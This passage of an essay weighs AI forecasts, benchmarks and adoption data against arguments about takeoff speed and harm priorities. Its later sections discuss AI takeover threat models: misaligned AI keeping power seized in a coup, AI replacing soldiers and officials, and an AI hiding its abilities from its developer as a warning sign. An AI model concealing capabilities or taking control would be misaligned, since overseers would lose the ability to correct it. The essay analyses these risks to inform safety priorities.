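These methods agree, but they share much of their evidence because most depend on data about one company. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic gives a speedup of only about 1.3, which would have been much less unexpected under the August model. The group also published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He thinks many of the people now revising their forecasts are catching up with what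 AI companies had been saying for months.

The group's other method compares events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff that AI 2027 set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Because the forecast moves by a year or more each time new data arrive, its date deserves less confidence than its direction.

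### Panels, surveys and a warning

A much larger group of forecasters expects AGI far later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale to businesses that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. For the forecast, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

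The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, but the experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

The panel's definition of AGI explains only part of the gap between its forecasts and the AI 2027 team's. The panel's AGI is harder to reach than strong AGI because it has to cover every desk job and persuade a majority of panellists. But it only has to beat a very good professional, while strong AGI has to match the best, and it would still count if it cost several times as much as a person. So most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI.

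The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and progress was already outpacing its short-range forecasts. One question used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

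Forecast dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, depend heavily on how advanced AI is defined. The newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports forecasts of February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

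Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has warned about a different event, an AI takeover. According to Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In a podcast that month, he described a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz summarises it, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He treats a takeover within 6 to 12 months as a serious possibility, and thinks the risk is high over three years. A takeover would require the systems to be misaligned and the controls on them to fail, as well as sufficient capability, so someone who agrees with Christiano about how fast AI is advancing could still put the risk much lower.

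Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a year for strong AGI. In Asterisk they argue that a laboratory cannot build it just by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn from its effects on the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In the joint essay, both groups agreed that AI would not be independently discovering new science in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious, even though people guided some of the work.

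### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

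His own forecasts for the expert panel were higher than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

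Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide calls the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, eerily accurate, but says that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point.

This record is a good reason to take short-range forecasts of AI capability seriously, especially the ones that sounded extreme. It is much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because people who underestimated progress over 18 months may have misjudged a single burst. Todd attributes part of his own error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

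### Two measures of capability

Developers run their models on different but overlapping sets of tests. To calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together. This makes it possible to compare two AI models that took different sets of tests, if enough other models took both. The index's points have no meaning by themselves, so the useful figure is how fast the best score rises.

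In September 2026 Epoch AI put that rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI 2027 team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had used 161 as the current level in August. On 9 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, and Epoch AI soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The 13-point rise from the August level took about three months, when it would have taken about 11 at the earlier rate.

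Three months is too short to establish a new trend, because companies release models in bursts. METR's separate analysis of Anthropic's version of the index covers a longer period. Its chart, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the index's yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It consists of real freelance projects, each with the client's brief, any accompanying files and the work a human professional delivered. An AI agent attempts each project, and evaluators judge whether a client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude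 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is four doublings in about a year. Todd points out that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so much of the progress happens while scores still look negligible. But a freelance project comes with a complete brief and ends with a delivery, while an employee also has to find out what the client wants, remember last year's decisions and deal with colleagues. And if an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, someone still has to identify which ones it got right.

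Like *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected most existing benchmarks to reach their ceilings by about 2027 or 2028, but the two sides disagree about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real jobs, so a perfect score on a programming test would not show that AI can replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

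### Availability, use and reliance

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse diffusion with deployment, which only makes a product available. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. No earlier technology reached so many people so quickly, but someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much in that total as a lawyer who drafts every contract with AI.

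Their example of slow adoption was that under 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day, but that changed quickly once OpenAI changed the product. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which could switch to longer reasoning automatically. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that daily use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people had apparently never opened the menu to switch models. This weakens the original figure as evidence of deep resistance, because a design change quickly removed the obstacle. The larger point about slow adoption still stands, because getting better answers does not by itself change how workplaces are organised.

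Estimates of AI use in American workplaces depend heavily on the measure, and they fall as it moves from trying AI to depending on it. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of businesses used AI and that the share was rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Todd uses a still stricter measure, the share of work tasks that AI assisted with, which was 5.7% at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected about 4%.

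Profits have changed least. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is some evidence against the view that better models quickly improve business results. But the survey question measures how many companies saw an effect, not how large it was, so gains at those companies could have grown while the share stayed flat.

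Call centres are a useful test of how fast AI is spreading because chatbots can directly answer customers' questions. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall ended more than a decade of growth and began in rich countries as chatbots spread. At that average rate, employment would take about 35 years to halve, which is close to the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the Philippines, by contrast, the industry association reported that contact centres and business process firms had about 60,000 more workers in 2025.

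Slow change still harms people. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their jobs took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A decline of 2% a year is easy to miss in national statistics, and a worker who takes a pay cut may never learn whether AI contributed to it.

### Does revenue measure diffusion?

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these workplace figures. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. In September, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was about $65 billion. AI 2027, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, had projected $38 billion for the largest company by then.

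Kokotajlo and Lifland consider revenue a decent indicator of how much real-world value AI provides. In a discussion under an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland said that stories about companies struggling to integrate AI should count for little compared with the revenue trend. The newsletter's author replied that revenue, then about $60 billion for the two companies, was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores suggest. The author saw the shortfall as consistent with AI being hard to integrate and with benchmarks overstating its abilities.

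Each side compares AI revenue with something different. Revenue of $100 billion looks like very fast diffusion next to the early sales of other technologies, but it is less than a thousandth of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers change what they do. A software firm that gives every programmer an expensive coding agent adds a lot to the total, while a hospital that rebuilds its admissions process around a cheap model adds very little.

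Revenue growth will be a better test of how fast AI is spreading than the current level of revenue. The AI 2027 team found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, or roughly tenfold a year at the earlier rate of progress. The team now expects it to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If total AI revenue grew even fivefold a year for two more years, it would reach $2.5 trillion. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much on tools they had not built into their work. If revenue stalled at a few hundred billion dollars while the index kept climbing, that would be strong evidence of bottlenecks outside the technology.

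### Slow diffusion or an early steep curve?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that models would improve rapidly while their economic effects remained gradual, and AI 2027 predicted the same. The joint essay says that until strong AGI exists, industries will hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust AI and build the systems around it. Because both sides expected this pattern, observing it cannot do much to show which side is right.

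Exponential growth is also hard to tell apart from steady growth at first. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If that share rose by three percentage points a year, it would be 8.7% at the end of 2026. If it doubled every year, it would be 11.4%, and a change in a survey's wording could produce a difference that small. By the end of 2028, the shares would be about 15% and 46%.

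Workplace data so far better support the view that AI is spreading slowly. Call centres have had capable chatbots for several years, but jobs there have fallen only slightly. The share of companies where AI has had any effect on profit did not rise while the models became much better. Business use is growing gradually, even though nearly every manager has heard of AI.

But most of these figures describe how people responded to older models. Companies had little reason to reorganise around an agent that could complete one freelance project in 40, and the agents that can complete two in five are only weeks old. When capability accelerates, the gap between what AI can do and what organisations do with it widens, even if organisations are also speeding up. So a wide gap in 2026 is weak evidence that the gap will stay wide.

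The most informative measurement would be how long companies take to hand a task over to AI once AI can do it reliably. Researchers could measure this delay at a typical company for tasks that AI first performed reliably in 2023, such as summarising customer complaints, and for tasks it could first do reliably in 2026. If the second delay is as long as the first, better models are not speeding up the later stages, which is what the normal technology view holds. If each generation of tasks takes half as long as the one before, the decades-long timeline in Narayanan and Kapoor's account will shorten.

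Other data would help to interpret the delay. Surveys could measure what share of working hours involves AI and which decisions it makes without a person checking them, instead of whether anyone has used it this year. Economists could compare output per worker in computing and publishing, where most firms use AI, with that in similar industries where few do. AI companies could publish what share of their revenue comes from customers outside software. In the joint essay, the two groups said they were working together on measures that would show which future is coming. Lifland expects plenty of such evidence before strong AGI arrives, but worries that none of it will be conclusive enough to change people's minds.

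However, diffusion data can miss the arrival of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, because only the company that built it needs to adopt it. Hospitals, banks and call centres could go on changing at 2% a year until the month an AI company no longer needed its researchers.

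## Would a fast takeoff make systemic harms matter less?

Fast AI progress could make some systemic harms much worse, and slow progress could still end in a lasting loss of human control. This complicates the simplest reading of the dispute, which is that fast progress is a reason to put catastrophes first and slow progress a reason to put systemic harms first, because they have years to build up.

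### Job losses over two years or twenty

The same number of lost jobs does more harm if the losses come quickly. Suppose a million people work in an occupation, 3% of them retire or leave each year, and AI halves the number of workers employers want. If the decline takes 23 years, employers can stop hiring and avoid dismissing anyone. If it takes two years, about 60,000 people leave on their own and employers dismiss about 440,000.

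Safety nets that cope with the slow decline may fail in the fast one. Unemployment insurance works because many people pay in while few draw benefits. Retraining works if employers are still hiring in the new occupation when the course ends, but a call-centre worker who starts a two-year bookkeeping course may find that AI has taken over most bookkeeping by then. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and companies who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill beforehand, which makes the replacement happen sooner.

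In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic who helped to organise the statement, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. He added that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Scott Alexander makes much the same argument for early work on misalignment.

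The statement is a call to prepare rather than a forecast. Michael Spence, one of the laureates, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are, and employment figures so far show little disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that once machines can do a task, its price falls and people move to work machines cannot yet do. Employers may also take decades to reorganise, so fast progress makes job losses worse only if it also speeds up diffusion.

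### A lead that grows

A small group that wanted to seize power with AI would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Today a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these people can refuse orders, and that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. AI that ran surveillance, weapons and administration could replace many of them.

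Takeoff speed affects how far ahead such a group could get. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. At an ordinary pace, courts, governments and other companies could resist it with tools almost as good as its own. If its progress became ten times as fast, six months would be worth five years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and those of late 2026.

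An AI company's leaders could keep their best model for themselves and use it for cyberattacks, blackmail or propaganda. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only one person, though this would take longer because the state would have to adopt the AI first. Both routes face physical limits, since a model in a data centre has no troops. Nobody has attempted anything like this with advanced AI, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about incentives and capabilities.

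A coup of this kind would have features of both systemic and catastrophic harms. It would concentrate power, which is a systemic harm, and leave a few people in control, but everyone else would lose control as completely as in an AI takeover. The plotters would also make an AI takeover easier, because they could not ask many people to check the AI's work without exposing the plot. They would have to trust the AI, and if it were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

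Narayanan and Kapoor usually propose countering concentrated power by making AI widely available. This would shrink any one group's lead but, as they acknowledge, might make a superintelligence harder to control. A fast takeoff would worsen this conflict because each month of delay in sharing a model would add more to the leader's advantage, and sharing it would give attackers more capability.

### Harms that could wait

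The best argument that a fast takeoff makes systemic harms matter less is that aligned superintelligence could help repair them. A polluted information ecosystem does less damage if a much better way of checking facts arrives in three years rather than thirty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people could leave to aligned superintelligence if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. They treat two kinds of problem separately: those that arise early, and those that people can solve only early on.

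Some systemic harms are easier to remedy later than others. An employer can replace a biased hiring program, and a later government can compensate the people the program rejected, but a group that has used AI to take over a country can prevent anyone from taking it back. MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly list the concentration of power and the lock-in of particular values alongside AI takeover among the challenges of rapid progress. People who expect an intelligence explosion can therefore still consider some systemic harms urgent.

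Leaving systemic harms for a superintelligence to fix later works only if it is aligned and its owners want to help. Someone who relies on this plan has a strong reason to put misalignment first.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without a jump in AI capabilities or a plot by AI systems. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. People earn money because employers need their work, and companies make consumer goods because people have money to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions responsive, but in this account they are more visible and perhaps less important than that dependence.

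The process they fear could go as follows:

1. AI does more and more kinds of work better or more cheaply than people. Companies that keep people in charge anyway lose business to companies that don't.
2. Workers receive a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments collect more revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They lose one of their reasons for educating people and keeping them productive.
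4. AI takes over police, military and administrative work. Fewer soldiers and officials are in a position to refuse an order, and a state that can predict protests has less to fear from them.
5. Companies that profit from these changes spend money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

This process can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. It starts as a set of systemic harms and ends in a lasting loss of human control, without misuse or misalignment in the usual sense.

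Systemic harm may begin before AI visibly replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business because they are efficient, but the people in them mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could drift away from what people value even though it is still credited to people.

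The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such a state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and has less need to bargain with everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it, saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a rich country whose citizens have little say in how the state is run, so it better illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose influence. A gradual process could eventually threaten human survival through absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford necessities.

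*Position* argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway offers some support for acting early, since it was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needed its workers, so its experience cannot show that democratic institutions would survive in a state that didn't. In this account, redistribution meant to make up for citizens' lost economic power could also reduce their political power, because people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than it depends on them.

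The warning might come late even if the process took decades. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for years and then collapse before automation is complete. Suppose a factory's product takes 100 equal tasks, of which people do 50. If machines take over 25 of those, the same workers can concentrate on the other 25 and the factory can make twice as much, so each worker becomes more valuable. This lasts only while a shortage of human labor limits production. Once the remaining tasks need fewer people than want to work, workers compete for them and wages fall sharply. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble would see them rise until near the end, and might then have only a few years to respond.

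### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who see their jobs disappearing may strike, vote for new parties or refuse to use AI, and governments may change course. He thinks social conflict makes a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely. He also thinks the conflict could start before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they could react suddenly and violently even if AI itself was improving slowly.

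*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives another reason for confidence: people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but worry that politicians will rely on AI to advise them, write the laws and even explain what the law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for this disagreement, which is whether people can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. If they can, they keep meaningful control even without supervising every decision. Delegation becomes an existential danger when they permanently lose the means to do so.

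Resistance probably works best early, because a strike only puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers. Slow change gives people longer to organise while they still have that leverage, but it may also give them fewer alarming events to organise around. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would go unopposed, but not a reason to think the opposition would win. The conflict he expects would also be a serious systemic harm.

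### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different route from systemic harm to catastrophe, called accumulative risk. Smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse, whereas decisive risk comes from a single abrupt event.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI spread too fast for workers to retrain. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, while a few companies control the most capable AI. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

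In Kasirzadeh's story, a healthier society might have survived the same attack. Systemic harms determine how much damage misuse does there, so investing in trustworthy news or secure jobs also reduces catastrophic risk. She wants different safeguards for decisive and accumulative risk, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of monitors in particular sectors to detect when smaller harms are adding up. Accumulative risk can also build quickly, since the rapid spread of AI is one of the things that weakens her imagined society.

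Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accumulated harms are serious but unlikely to be existential. History gives this some support, since past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and notes that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But connections also spread help, including vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

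The historical reply is less convincing against gradual disempowerment. In the Industrial Revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as a precedent, workers eventually won shorter hours, safer factories and the vote, partly because factories and armies needed them. If AI removed that need, people could not count on a similar recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need to remain, since they predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Their reply therefore depends on whether people remain necessary, which depends more on how capable AI eventually becomes than on how fast it advances.

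### Unlike earlier technologies without a takeoff

A 2026 forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that people may not remain necessary. For years, a chess player working with a computer could beat the best computer playing alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' advantage in chess to speed, and expect people assisted by AI to keep up in most other fields. The post gives two counterexamples, predicting the shapes of proteins and proving theorems, where it says something other than speed held people back. The mathematical results of late 2026 strengthen the second example.

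The post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market in 2035, but argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. How quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI depends on how those institutions work, and is little guide to what AI will be able to replace once they have adopted it. Electricity also took decades to reorganise factories, but it never competed for the factory manager's job, as AI might.

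However, some work may keep its value because a person does it. The post cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend a growing share of their money on such work, but it also notes that television has largely replaced live storytellers. Even if Imas is right, people could keep their incomes but lose their influence, because a government doesn't depend on musicians or waiters the way it depends on soldiers and taxpayers.

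In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI is moving towards replacing most human work but doubt that it will do so within a few years. Gradual disempowerment requires only the claim about direction, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly suggests it would come later but doesn't rule it out.

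### Smith's doubts about the debate

Economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should centre on takeoff. He says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent it. On one side, he cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain costs more. On the other, he cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

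Smith's first priority is engineered disease, and in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) he calls AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity. He compares the human body to software with flaws that an attacker can exploit, and thinks plenty of people would be willing to ask AI for help exploiting them. This danger requires a sufficiently capable model and a determined attacker, but not an intelligence explosion. A person can therefore agree with Ramez Naam that no explosion is imminent and still put a catastrophic harm ahead of systemic ones.

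Smith's scepticism about the debate is well founded for pandemics, but takeoff speed remains important for misalignment and for seizures of power.

### When speed reverses the order

A fast takeoff most clearly reverses the order of priorities for someone who worries mainly about systemic harms that society can repair later. They may put biased hiring, polluted information and poor working conditions first if takeoff lasts thirty years, but misalignment first if it lasts one. If there is only a year to test controls on AI, that work has to come early, while better hiring software can wait.

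A faster takeoff makes a coup easier and misaligned AI harder to catch, so for someone mainly concerned about concentrated power, speed alone doesn't determine whether to put that risk or misalignment first. The same applies to mass unemployment if employers adopt AI quickly, because a faster takeoff then raises that risk too. If they don't, a fast takeoff changes the risk of catastrophe much more than it changes the number of jobs.

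In an AI-enabled coup, an accumulative collapse or gradual disempowerment, systemic and catastrophic harms are stages of one process, so ranking one above the other makes little sense. It is more useful to ask when the process becomes irreversible and what would delay that point. Narayanan suggests regulating the closed loop in which AI would improve itself, which he considers a more important and tractable target than the amount of computing power a developer uses. A rule that kept people involved in that loop could limit how quickly one group's lead grew and would give developers more time to test their controls.

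## At what speed of change does the order reverse?

The speed at which the order reverses depends on how long institutions take to act, how likely a fast takeoff is, and how much harm each kind of work can avert, so no single speed applies to everyone. Two calculations with assumed numbers illustrate how these quantities interact.

### Response time

Suppose the first clear warning of a catastrophic danger appears, perhaps when an AI system hides its abilities from its developer. Suppose also that at today's pace of AI progress the danger would arrive ten years after the warning, and that institutions need five years to notice the warning, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. If AI progresses at m times today's pace, institutions have 10 ÷ m years before the danger arrives.

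| Pace of progress | Years from warning to danger | Result of a five-year response |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 | Five years to spare |
| 2 times | 5 | Just in time |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 1.7 years too late |
| 10 times | 1 | Four years too late |

Learning from experience works until AI progress more than doubles in speed. If the speed triples, work on the remedy has to begin 1.7 years before the warning.

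The table assumes a constant pace, but a feedback loop in AI research would make the pace rise. Suppose progress is normal in the first year after the warning and then doubles in speed every year. The first three years would bring seven years' worth of normal progress (one, two and four), and the next three years' worth would take only about four and a half months. A government that assumed the pace would stay constant after the warning would expect to have ten years, but it would have about 3.4.

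Five years is an optimistic response time for a major law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are now due to take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, after an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The first of these duties would then apply about six years and seven months after the proposal, and the rest after seven years and three months. With response times that long, learning from experience would fail once progress ran at about 1.5 or 1.4 times today's pace.

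Narrow rules can take effect faster. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply, just over four months after the amendment came into force. But lawmakers could describe that harm in a sentence, and few people defended it. They would probably find it harder to agree on a remedy for misaligned AI.

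Governments can shorten their response time before they know what they will have to respond to. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock that the legal institute LawAI published in April 2026, proposes that governments build the capacity to regulate now and decide later whether to use it. It recommends powers to collect information from AI companies, staff who can test models, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. It expects the main cost to fall on taxpayers rather than on AI companies. The argument assumes that this capacity is slow to build, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably miss its chance to act proportionately. If such preparation cut the response time in the example from five years to two and a half, learning from experience would work with AI advancing at up to four times today's pace.

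Crossing the threshold removes one reason for putting catastrophes second, that people can deal with them once the evidence is in, but it does not automatically put them first. The same calculation applies to systemic harms if AI also spreads faster, since governments need years to reform unemployment insurance. Comparing the two kinds of harm requires estimating what work on each would achieve.

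### The break-even probability

Someone with one year of work to give could spend it on systemic harms or on catastrophic risks without knowing whether takeoff will be slow or fast. Let p be the probability that it is fast, and let four numbers stand for the harm that the year of work would avert:

- Ss and Sf are the harm averted by work on systemic harms if takeoff is slow or fast.
- Cs and Cf are the harm averted by work on catastrophic risks if takeoff is slow or fast.

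On average, a year on systemic harms averts (1 − p)Ss + pSf, and a year on catastrophic risks averts (1 − p)Cs + pCf. The two are equally good when

(1 − p)(Ss − Cs) = p(Cf − Sf).

The left side is what the person can expect to lose by working on catastrophic risks when takeoff turns out to be slow. The right side is the expected loss from working on systemic harms when it turns out to be fast. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

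p* = (Ss − Cs) / [(Ss − Cs) + (Cf − Sf)]

If work on systemic harms does more good in a slow world and work on catastrophic harms does more good in a fast one, catastrophic harms should come first whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is above p*. The table uses invented values, with Ss set to 1 as the unit.

| Assumption | Cs | Cf | Sf | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
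| Systemic work achieves more in a fast world | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Catastrophic work achieves more in a slow world | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 9% |
| Catastrophic work achieves less in a fast world | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |

With the starting values, a person who thinks a slow takeoff is five times as likely as a fast one is indifferent between the two kinds of work. Sf might be as high as 4, because a fast takeoff makes coups easier and, if employers adopt AI quickly, makes unemployment worse. Setting Sf to 4, with the other values unchanged, raises the threshold from 17% to 44%.

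If Cf is no greater than Sf, the order does not reverse, however likely a fast takeoff is. This could be true even if the catastrophe would be enormous, because Cf measures what a year of work can prevent. If misaligned AI would arrive too quickly for anyone to act, Cf would be close to zero. If Cs were already as large as Ss, catastrophes would come first or tie even in a slow world, provided that work on them achieved more in a fast one. Someone who fears that existing models could enable an engineered pandemic might hold that view.

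Whether the order reverses also depends on how "fast" is defined. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the odds of compressing three years of AI progress into one at 60%, which is above the 44% threshold, and the odds of compressing ten years into one at 20%, which is below it.

The formula compares one more year of work on each problem, so it does not show that society should move everyone from one to the other. The first thousand people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next thousand, and the four numbers would change as people moved.

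It also treats the two kinds of work as independent, although the value of each depends on how the other turns out. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026) multiplies any reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one, and any improvement in that future by the chance that no takeover happens. Preventing a coup, for instance, achieves little if misaligned AI takes over a month later. If a fast world had a 50% chance of takeover and Sf would otherwise be 4, the true value of Sf might be only 2, and the threshold would fall from 44% to 21%.

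### Four combinations

Short or long timelines and fast or slow takeoffs give four combinations. In this table, a short timeline means strong AGI arrives within about five years, and a long one means it takes twenty years or more. As in the starting values above, the priorities assume that catastrophic work has the advantage in a fast takeoff and systemic work has it in a slow one.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
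|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Strong AGI comes soon but stays near human level for decades. Systemic harms come first, and people can test controls on real systems as they go. | There is little time before strong AGI or after it. Catastrophes come first, and only work that pays off within a few years is useful against them. |
| **Long timeline** | Institutions have decades both before and after. This is the best case for putting systemic harms first. | Institutions have decades before but almost no time after. Systemic harms can take most of today's effort, but slow work on catastrophe has to start now. |

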